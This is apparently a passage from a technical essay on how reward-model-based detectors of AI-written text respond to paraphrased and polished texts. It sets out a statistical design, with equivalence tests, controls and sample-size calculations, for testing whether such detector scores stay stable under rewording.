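Liu and colleagues tried ten model pairs. Averaged over unattacked texts and four kinds of attack, the AUROC ranged from 73.7% for Qwen3-8B to 97.2% for the two small Llama-3.2 pairs. Size did not help, since Llama-3.1-8B reached only 88.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that IRM works better when its models are related to the generator. The Llama-3.2-1B pair did best on text by Llama 2, and the Gemma pair did best on text by PaLM 2, another Google model. But the Llama pair also did well on text by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so being related to the generator explains only part of its lead.

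Another possible cause is how much chat-like text each base model was trained on before tuning. If the base model already writes like a chatbot, the ratio between the two models has little difference to measure. Whatever the reason, someone who picked a pair without testing it could easily end up with a mediocre detector, and the theory behind implicit rewards provides no way to choose a pair.

### When a machine rewords a person's text

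DetectRL also has a test in which only the human texts are paraphrased, as when someone writes a draft and then runs it through a paraphrasing program. A score insensitive to paraphrasing would keep that draft in the human range.

Liu and colleagues report IRM's AUROC with the Llama pair separately for each kind of rewording. The last column gives the bell-curve model's estimate of how many reworded human texts IRM would flag at a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered ones.

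| Human texts | AUROC | Separation from machine texts | Estimated share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.94 | 3.26 | 1% |
| Back-translated | 95.54 | 2.40 | 7% |
| Paraphrased by DIPPER | 94.39 | 2.25 | 9% |
| Polished by a chat model | 85.36 | 1.49 | 29% |

By this estimate, polishing raised the scores of human texts by about 1.8 standard deviations, five times as much as rewording lowered the scores of machine texts. IRM's score is therefore sensitive to rewording. All three methods moved human writing towards the machine range, and the same tendency may have kept the reworded machine texts there. Rewording a chatbot's essay would do little to help a student avoid detection, but students who had a chatbot polish their own essays would be much more likely to be falsely accused.

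Zero-shot detectors have this problem to a lesser degree. At a 1% threshold, the nine detectors in Shill and Nandi's test flagged between 5% and 14% of polished human texts from DetectRL. Binoculars flagged 14% of the polished texts, 8% of DIPPER's paraphrases and almost none of the back-translations. These rates were measured, while the 29% figure for IRM is only a conversion from AUROC.

When Liu and colleagues pooled the three kinds of rewording, the AUROCs were 80.84% for IRM and 76.02% for ReMoDetect, down from 98.94% and 97.12%. The pooled figures are probably too low, because IRM's separate results average 91.8% and the pooled result should be close to that if the texts are the same.

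A labelling mistake could explain the difference. Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled as human in one of DetectRL's test sets are machine texts. They don't name the set, but it may be the paraphrased one, because 336 is exactly a third of the texts and the paraphrased human texts come in three kinds. For IRM's average to fall to 80.84%, its AUROC on one third of the texts would have to be between 53% and 63%, as one would expect when comparing machine texts with each other. IRM's AUROC on each of the other sets of the right size is above 95%, which is too high for a set with that many wrong labels.

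ReMoDetect's true result is harder to estimate. If the mislabelled texts scored like ordinary machine texts, its AUROC on the real human paraphrases would be about 89%. If they scored lower, as reworded machine texts may do, the true figure would be closer to the reported 76%. Either way, some rise in the scores of human texts is to be expected, because ReMoDetect was trained to rank half-rephrased human answers above untouched ones.

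The two GRM models showed the opposite pattern. Rewording the human texts raised their AUROCs, from 57.9% to 68.5% and from 54.8% to 63.7%, so the reworded human texts must have received lower rewards. Rewording the machine texts lowered the AUROCs to 46.5% and 44.6%, so their rewards fell as well. In each case the average shift was between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. Both models seem to give reworded texts lower scores by about the same amount, whether a human or a machine wrote the original.

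### Who wrote a polished text

DetectRL labels a polished text by who wrote the draft, so flagging a polished human text counts as an error. But the polishing prompt asks for more than corrected spelling. In one example, the person wrote that a type of algebra "frequently causes difficulties in applications", and the chat model changed this to "often poses challenges in applications". The polished text keeps the person's claim but contains several words chosen by the model.

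Liu and colleagues consider IRM's higher scores for such texts intuitive, since a chat model makes the writing more fluent and fluent writing earns higher rewards. On that view, IRM correctly detects machine wording and the label is wrong. A journal that requires authors to disclose any AI editing might accept that. But a school that permits AI proofreading and forbids AI drafting needs DetectRL's label, which makes the same high score a false alarm.

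Polished text retains some evidence of whether a human or a machine wrote the draft. When Shill and Nandi compared polished human texts with polished machine texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 75%, down from 96% for unpolished texts. An AUROC of 75% is too low to support an accusation. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for ReMoDetect or IRM. Because polishing pushes human texts towards the high scores that machine texts already have, IRM could well do worse on this comparison than its results on reworded machine text suggest.

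## How to test whether a reward score is insensitive to rewording

Measuring the score shift directly, instead of inferring it from accuracy, is quick. Lee and colleagues scored 300 news texts with ReMoDetect in under nine seconds on one graphics card. Most of the work is making pairs of texts that differ only in wording.

A test of whether a reward score is insensitive to rewording can follow the design in Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan wanted to detect changes in a language model's behaviour after further training. The method first compares the model with itself to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. It then measures changes of known strength. Kaplan also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference.

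### The hypothesis as a number

A claim that the score "doesn't change much" can't fail a test until someone says how much is too much. For a prompt *x*, a text *y* and its paraphrase *ỹ*, let

$$s=\frac{r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)}{\sigma_H}$$

where $\sigma_H$ is the standard deviation of the rewards of human texts. This is the score shift in the unit that matters for detection. A reasonable hypothesis is that the mean of *s* lies between −0.2 and 0.2 when the paraphrases keep the meaning.

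The tester has to justify the 0.2 margin before seeing any results. In medicine, such margins can come from what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where patients say they feel slightly better after a change of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. For a detector, the obvious basis is the number of texts it misses. Under the equal-variance bell-curve model, a shift of −0.2 lowers the hit rate by at most 8 percentage points, wherever the threshold is. For example, a detector that caught 50% of machine texts would then catch 42%.

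This margin is strict, because every loss of separation estimated for reward-based detectors in the previous sections exceeded it. The smallest was about 0.25, for IRM with the Gemma pair.

A mean near zero can also hide large shifts in both directions. If the shifts follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.8, about a fifth of the paraphrases move the score by more than 1. Lee and colleagues call the score independent of minor variations in a sentence, which is a stronger claim than a stable average. A second hypothesis could therefore be that 90% of the shifts fall between −0.5 and 0.5, which for a bell curve around zero requires a standard deviation of no more than about 0.3.

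Finally, a detector is only worth testing if it works on the original texts. Requiring a separation of at least 1 on those texts is lenient, but several of the newer reward models that Liu and colleagues tried would not meet it.

### Texts and paraphrases

A workable test set has 250 prompts, divided between news, stories and expert answers, with one human text for each prompt. The safest human texts are those published before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Five current chat models from different companies then answer every prompt, which makes 1,250 machine texts.

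The models should write from a title or a question. In the example pairs that Lee and colleagues print, the machine text begins with the same words as the human text, so a paraphraser would reword some human writing along with the machine's.

Four paraphrasers can produce eight versions of each text:

| Paraphraser | Versions |
|---|---|
| T5, sentence by sentence | One, with Lee and colleagues' published settings |
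| DIPPER | L20, L40 and L60 |
| A chat model that wrote none of the texts | A few words changed, every sentence reworded, a free rewrite |
| Back-translation | One |

That gives 10,000 paraphrases of machine texts and 2,000 of human texts. For the chat model, the prompt from *reWordBench* is a good starting point, but it includes an instruction to keep the style. At least the free rewrite should omit that instruction, so that the style can change too.

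The settings of different paraphrasers aren't comparable, so the tester should measure how many words each paraphrase changed and group the pairs by that number. Only the group with the fewest changes tests Lee and colleagues' argument, which is about changing a few words. The groups with more changes are closer to what an attacker would do.

Varying the strength of the paraphrase also tests a theoretical claim. Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards depend more on particular words than ordinary rewards do. If they are right, each additional changed word should move IRM's score more than it moves an ordinary reward model's score. IRM's good results on DetectRL make this an open question.

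Choosing texts by their scores biases the test. If a tester uses only the machine texts that the detector catches, some of them will have scored high because their particular wording happened to suit the reward model. The reworded versions lack that chance advantage, so the average score falls even if rewording has no systematic effect.

### Checking the meaning

A similarity score, like the one Krishna and colleagues used, detects a change of topic but may not detect a missing "not". An entailment model is a better check on details. It takes two texts and estimates whether the second must be true if the first is. Running it in both directions reveals both dropped and added facts. If the paraphrase has dropped a fact, the original still entails the paraphrase, but the paraphrase no longer entails the original. An added fact has the reverse effect.

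Entailment models make mistakes, especially on long texts, so people should also read a random sample of perhaps 200 pairs of originals and paraphrases. The study should report results both for all paraphrases and for only those that pass the entailment check, because the hypothesis concerns faithful paraphrases, but a detector in use also has to score unfaithful ones.

The argument assumes that people like both versions about equally, so human raters should check this too. They should read both versions without knowing which is the original and pick the one they prefer. If 55% pick the original, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the difference at 0.2 reward points. Ruling out a preference that strong in either direction takes about 1,080 independent judgements, which is probably the most expensive part of the test. Without these judgements, we can't tell whether a changed score is an error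 or correctly reflects a worse text.

### The prompt

A teacher rarely knows the prompt behind an essay, so the tester has to choose a substitute and use the same one for the original, the paraphrase and the human text.

The main condition can use either an empty prompt or a short general one, because both are possible in practice. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used a general one, putting "Write a movie review:" before every IMDB review they scored. A second run with the real prompts would show how much the result depends on this choice.

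For every prompt, the paraphraser should change only the response. The whole input also has to fit within the reward model's token limit. Otherwise, a paraphrase slightly longer than the original may lose its last sentences, which alone may change its score.

### Controls

**Reworded human texts.** The eight versions of each human text show what a paraphraser does to any text it processes.

Each chat model answers every prompt a second time. The average difference in reward score between the first and second answers should be zero, which is Kaplan's check of a model against itself. The spread of these differences gives a yardstick for paraphrasing. If the score shifts from paraphrasing vary as much, rewording has moved individual scores about as much as writing a new answer would.

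In the main test, the tester converts every text to plain text before anyone rewords it. As a control, the reward model also scores the chat models' answers with their original formatting. Suppose that removing the formatting lowers the reward by 0.30, and that a plain paraphrase scores 0.35 lower than the formatted original. Only 0.05 of that drop would be due to the rewording. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures such features by counting line breaks, exclamation marks and the pairs of asterisks that mark bold text.

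To control for length, the tester repeats the analysis on pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 5%. Subtracting a standard correction for length would be riskier, because reward models don't all respond to length in the same way. *One Bias After Another* found that a reward model built on DeBERTa, as ReMoDetect's is, scores wordy answers higher, while newer models can overcorrect and score them lower. Truncating the longer text, as Krishna and colleagues did, is also a poor choice here. Cutting a text off midway barely affects a score based on word probabilities, but a reward model may well give an unfinished answer a lower score.

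**Fluency.** Another repeat uses only pairs whose average log probability per token differs by less than 0.1 under a language model that none of the detectors uses. Rewording itself changes fluency, so these are the pairs where the paraphraser happened to do little damage, and they may not be typical. The result for all pairs should therefore remain the main one.

A quick test can also show in advance whether a reward model is prone to errors over length and layout. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. These controls matter most for a reward model that often scores the longer answer higher.

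Including a case with a known answer helps check the test. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of a reward model, one with a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. A working test should find that paraphrasing shifts scores less in the version with the penalty.

### Rewriting a rewrite

A program that rewords a text also makes changes nobody asked for. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instructions. Their method estimates how much one attribute of a text, such as its length or sentiment, affects the reward, and it rewrites the text twice to cancel the effect of the unwanted changes.

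One test measured how starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward, which it should not do. Typos were added to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see" and had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to begin with "It" again, the typos stayed fixed, and the reward was still −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is correct.

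If Re(*y*, *w*) is a rewrite of *y* that gives the attribute the value *w*, the estimate for a text that starts with the attribute (*w* = 1) is

$$\delta=r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Averaging this over many texts gives the effect of the attribute. As Reber and colleagues added typos to more words in the vowel reviews, the estimate from single rewrites moved steadily away from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

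The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes are the same on average in both directions and don't depend on what the text was like before. It also assumes that these changes add a fixed amount to the reward, whatever the attribute's value.

Paraphrasing has no opposite, since nobody can ask a program to turn a paraphrase back into a text that isn't one. The method therefore can't be applied to it directly, but it can measure the effect of a particular kind of rewording, such as making a text less formal. Suppose a formal answer has a reward of 3.0, an informal rewrite has 1.4, and a formal rewrite of that has 2.0. The informal wording accounts for 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 points. The other 1.0 point of the fall comes from the rewriter's habits, because the first and last versions are equally formal. (A real estimate would average over many texts.)

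A detector's score still falls by the full 1.6 points. Double rewriting helps explain a shift, but detection depends on the shift between the original and its paraphrase.

A simpler variation, which is not part of *RATE*, is to paraphrase each paraphrase again with the same program and compare the scores of the two paraphrases. Both have the paraphraser's style. If the first round lowers the reward by 0.5 on average and the second leaves the average unchanged, the loss probably came from replacing one program's style with another's. The spread of score changes in the second round then shows how much the score depends on word choice within a single style. This works only if one round replaces most of the original style. A program that swaps a fifth of the words in the first round will swap another fifth in the second, so the two paraphrases will still differ in style.

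A rewriter can also answer a question instead of rewriting it, as GPT-4o often did. One response in the tests asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". GPT-4o's version explained that Task Rabbit is a service for finding help with chores, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The entailment check should catch cases like this.

All of this is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

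### What to measure

Before scoring any machine text, the tester scores 1,000 human texts that appear nowhere else in the experiment. The tester uses these scores to calculate $\sigma_H$ and to set the threshold at the score that only ten of the texts exceed, then keeps that threshold fixed. With ten texts above it, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the tester should also report how many of the other 250 human texts score above the threshold.

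For each paraphraser and strength, the results should include:

- the mean and standard deviation of the shifts
- the mean shift as a share of the gap between machine and human scores
- AUROC before and after rewording, against the unaltered human texts
- the hit rate at the frozen threshold before and after rewording
- the share of reworded human texts that exceed the same threshold

The share of the gap allows comparisons between detectors. A shift of −0.15 standard deviations removes 5% of a gap of 3 standard deviations but 12% of a gap of 1.3. The share is also unaffected by the noise that can make a weak detector look stable.

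Log-likelihood, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars should score the same pairs. Comparing their shifts with the reward score's shows whether the reward score is steadier than the scores it is supposed to improve on. Using the same texts for every detector makes this comparison precise.

### The equivalence test

Suppose a tester scores 20 pairs and finds a mean shift of −0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A *t*-test gives a *p*-value of 0.11, which is not significant, so the tester might report that rewording had no effect. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.01, so the data are compatible with a large loss. A non-significant result can mean that there is no real difference or that the sample was too small to find one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading such a result as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations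 in the scientific literature.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It begins by assuming that the shift is too large and asks whether the data rule this out. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Test whether the data reject a mean shift of −0.2 or lower.
2. Test whether the data reject a mean shift of 0.2 or higher.
3. Conclude that the shift is negligible only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

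There is an easier way to get the same answer. As Tomek and colleagues explain, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. (It is 90% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.)

The number of pairs depends on the margin and on how much the shifts vary. If the true mean shift is zero, the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the tester wants a 90% chance of passing, the number is

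$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+1.645)\times 0.8}{0.2}\right)^2\approx 174$$

The first 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The second comes from the 10% chance of failing, which splits into 5% at each end. The standard deviation of 0.8 is a guess, and a pilot with 50 pairs would give a better estimate. The test needs 44 pairs if the standard deviation is 0.4, and 390 if it is 1.2.

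The true shift has an even larger effect on the number of pairs needed. If rewording lowers the score by 0.1, half of what the hypothesis allows, the test needs about 550 pairs to have the same chance of passing.

An ordinary test and an equivalence test can agree or disagree in every combination, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out. With a standard deviation of 0.8, all four look like this:

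| Pairs | Mean shift | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Negligible shift shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.30 | −0.61 to 0.01 | No | No |
| 174 | −0.30 | −0.40 to −0.20 | Yes | No |
| 174 | −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.05 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, rewording does lower the score, but by too little to matter.

Tomek and colleagues provide a free online calculator for the test itself, and Lakens, in *Shiny App for TOSTER equivalence test*, provides one that also calculates the number of pairs. For paired data, Lakens's calculator requires the standard deviation of the differences, which is 0.8 here. It also allows the margin to be entered in Cohen's *d*, with the standard deviation left at 1, but a tester who enters 0.2 that way gets about 271 pairs. That number is correct for a margin of 0.2 times the standard deviation of the shifts,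 which is 0.16 in the unit used here, not the intended 0.2.

### Several pairs from one prompt

The 1,250 machine texts come from 250 prompts, five for each prompt. If a prompt asks for a legal definition, all five answers may lose reward when a paraphraser replaces the legal terms, so the five shifts are not independent evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a correction for this, because treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small.

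If each prompt provides *m* pairs whose shifts have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent pairs they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,250 pairs are worth about 417. This is still more than 174.

Kaplan had six paraphrases of each test question and resampled whole questions, an approach that also works here. The program draws 250 prompts at random from the 250, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the pairs for each prompt it draws and calculates their mean shift. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 90% of the means form the confidence interval, and the tester checks whether the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

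To show that the score withstands all eight versions of each text, a tester needs every version to pass, and no correction for multiple tests is necessary. With 174 independent pairs for each version, a score that rewording doesn't affect would pass all eight tests only 43% of the time, assuming that the results are independent. About 273 pairs for each version would raise this to 90%. If the tester instead wants to name whichever paraphrasers the score withstood, the eight results need a correction such as Holm's, which *evalci* applies to every comparison, not just the ones someone chooses to report.

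A detector that passes every test may still fail on rewordings chosen to defeat it, because the tests measure only the average effect of ordinary paraphrases.

### What each explanation predicts

A small loss of accuracy has several possible explanations besides the one that Lee and colleagues propose. The controls make it possible to tell them apart:

| Explanation | Reworded machine texts | Reworded human texts | Other evidence |
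|---|---|---|---|
| People like both versions equally, and the reward reflects this | Mean near zero, small spread | Mean near zero, small spread | The same for every paraphraser, and raters show no preference |
| The gap was wide to begin with | Clear fall | No prediction | The hit rate falls much more than AUROC |
| The detector is noisy | Small fall in standard deviations | Small shift | It loses as large a share of its gap as the word-probability scores do |
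| The reward model likes the paraphraser's style | Mean near zero | Clear rise | The mean changes with the paraphraser |
| The detector trained on rephrased text | Smaller fall than without that training | Larger rise than without it | The base reward model shows neither effect |
| The reward model relies on phrasing | Large spread, perhaps with a fall | Large spread | The spread approaches that of fresh answers |

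The hypothesis should have to pass the equivalence test on human texts as well as machine texts, because human texts best distinguish the original claim from the explanation based on the paraphraser's style. If T5 lowered the rewards of machine texts by 0.05 and raised those of human texts by 0.40, the machine texts alone would pass the test, and the tester would wrongly conclude that wording has no effect.

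Noise from differences between topics cancels in the shift, because the original and its paraphrase are on the same topic. The individual shifts can therefore be small even though the detector is poor, and only the share of the gap measures how much rewording has weakened detection.

Testing the explanation based on training requires another copy of ReMoDetect, trained without the half-rephrased texts. A small team could do this, since Lee and colleagues trained the original for one pass on about 2,200 examples from HC3 and did most of their development on a single graphics card. Comparing the two copies on the same pairs would show whether the half-rephrased texts made the score steadier or only widened the gap it started with.
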